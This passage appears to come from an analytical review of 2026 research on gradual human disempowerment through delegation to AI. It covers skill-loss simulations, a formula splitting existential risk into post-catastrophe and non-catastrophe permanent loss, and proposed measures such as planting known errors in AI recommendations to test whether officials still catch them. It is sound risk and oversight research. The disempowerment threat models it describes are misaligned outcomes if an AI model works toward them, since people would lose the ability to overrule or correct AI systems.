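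As historical support, Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper gives this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages may refer to prevention and crisis spending combined. Most of the decline happened before governments could have delegated much to AI, so the figures might be evidence that governments neglect prevention, but not that AI makes them do so.

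Balancing forces matter more in the model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). People gain skill by doing tasks themselves and lose it by delegating them to AI, and they delegate more when AI outperforms them or when others are delegating. In simulations, skill stays above 80% of its maximum while AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts. Skill falls to 59% when AI is 85% as capable, and to 16% when AI is 90% as capable. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves much more skill.

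GPT-4 passed the 85% threshold in March 2023 by the paper's own measure, an average of four professional and academic benchmarks. If the threshold is real, the world crossed it more than three years ago, although skills would take time to decline. But the evidence for the threshold is thin. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access to represent delegation. The model fits well with only three parameters, while a separate straight line for each country fits slightly better but needs 30 parameters in total. None of those countries suffered a collapse, so the data can't show that one happens at 85%.

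Losing skills is also different from losing influence. A population's skill at mathematics, for example, doesn't determine whether it can remove its government. A model of individual reliance on AI is a model of disempowerment only if it represents how lost skill affects who can overrule whom.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also proves that, in its model, different starting points can lead to different long-run outcomes, and delegation can bring short-term gains followed by long-term losses. Tipping points are easy to produce in equations but much harder to locate in real institutions, and none of these models has been used to locate one.

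### Permanence as a separate claim

Published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks the risk into stages without simulating them. Engineers use failure-mode analysis to list the ways each part of a machine could fail, usually with scores for likelihood and severity. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the idea of tracing failures and the barriers against them, but give no scores or probabilities. They divide existential outcomes into those that follow an AI-related catastrophe and those that don't:

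P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, if catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe).

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis belongs in the first term of this sum and gradual disempowerment in the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the chance that it leads to permanent loss is 10%, and the chance of permanent loss without one is 1%. The total is 1.2%. A risk assessment that included only losses that follow a catastrophe would give 0.2% and miss five-sixths of the total. Leaving out the last term amounts to assuming that it is zero, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out.

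They also distinguish delegation from disempowerment. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost nothing important if the council can change the system's goals or replace it. Disempowerment becomes existential only when people have permanently lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This standard is rightly demanding. Even a century without recovery wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

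The analysis represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means strong human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the scale has no units and no agreed method of measurement, so a regulator would learn nothing from a score of 0.6. They also distinguish how much influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of it. People in a country under temporary emergency rule might have little influence now but an excellent chance of avoiding permanent loss. The reverse might be true in a comfortable democracy that was dismantling its last manual systems.

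### What researchers could measure

Existing records contain some of the data needed to measure this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's part in company decisions, popular culture and lawmaking, and Sahoo suggests signs that an institution is losing the ability to disagree with its AI systems.

| Quantity | Where the data might come from | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
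| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Company records | Whether people could have reversed them |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | Platforms and publishers | Whether it changes what people value |
| How quickly AI makes recommendations and officials decide on them | Government logs | Whether officials had time to think |
| How long experts stay in long-term planning jobs | Staff records | Why they leave |
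| How often people challenge AI recommendations | Government logs | Whether silence means agreement |
| How far policy departs from what people want | Surveys and policy records | Whether AI caused the difference |

The number of challenges is the easiest of these to misread. Officials might stop objecting because the advice has improved, because they no longer understand it, or because objections never succeed. Sahoo warns that an appeals process can make matters worse if it makes decisions look legitimate while almost every appeal fails.

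An institution could distinguish between these explanations by occasionally inserting a recommendation with a known error, with safeguards to stop anyone from carrying it out. A low number of challenges would be reassuring if officials caught 90% of the planted errors, but not if they caught 10%. Repeating the test every year would show whether their ability to catch errors was declining, which is close to what Sahoo's C is supposed to represent.

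The effect of public resistance on delegation, b, is harder to measure. Researchers can count strikes, protests and cancelled AI contracts, but a large protest may achieve nothing. To estimate b, they could compare similar towns or agencies where opponents of an AI system narrowly won or lost a vote, and see how much each delegated several years later. A result from a period when AI did a tenth of the work might still not hold when AI did most of it, and it would not hold if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

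Nobody has a measure of whether a whole society could recover its influence. A single agency could get some evidence about itself by running for a week without AI, or by ordering a major change to an AI system's goals and seeing whether staff could carry it out. But if agencies ran these tests at different times, each could borrow people and information from the others, so all of them might pass even if they could not have done so at the same time.
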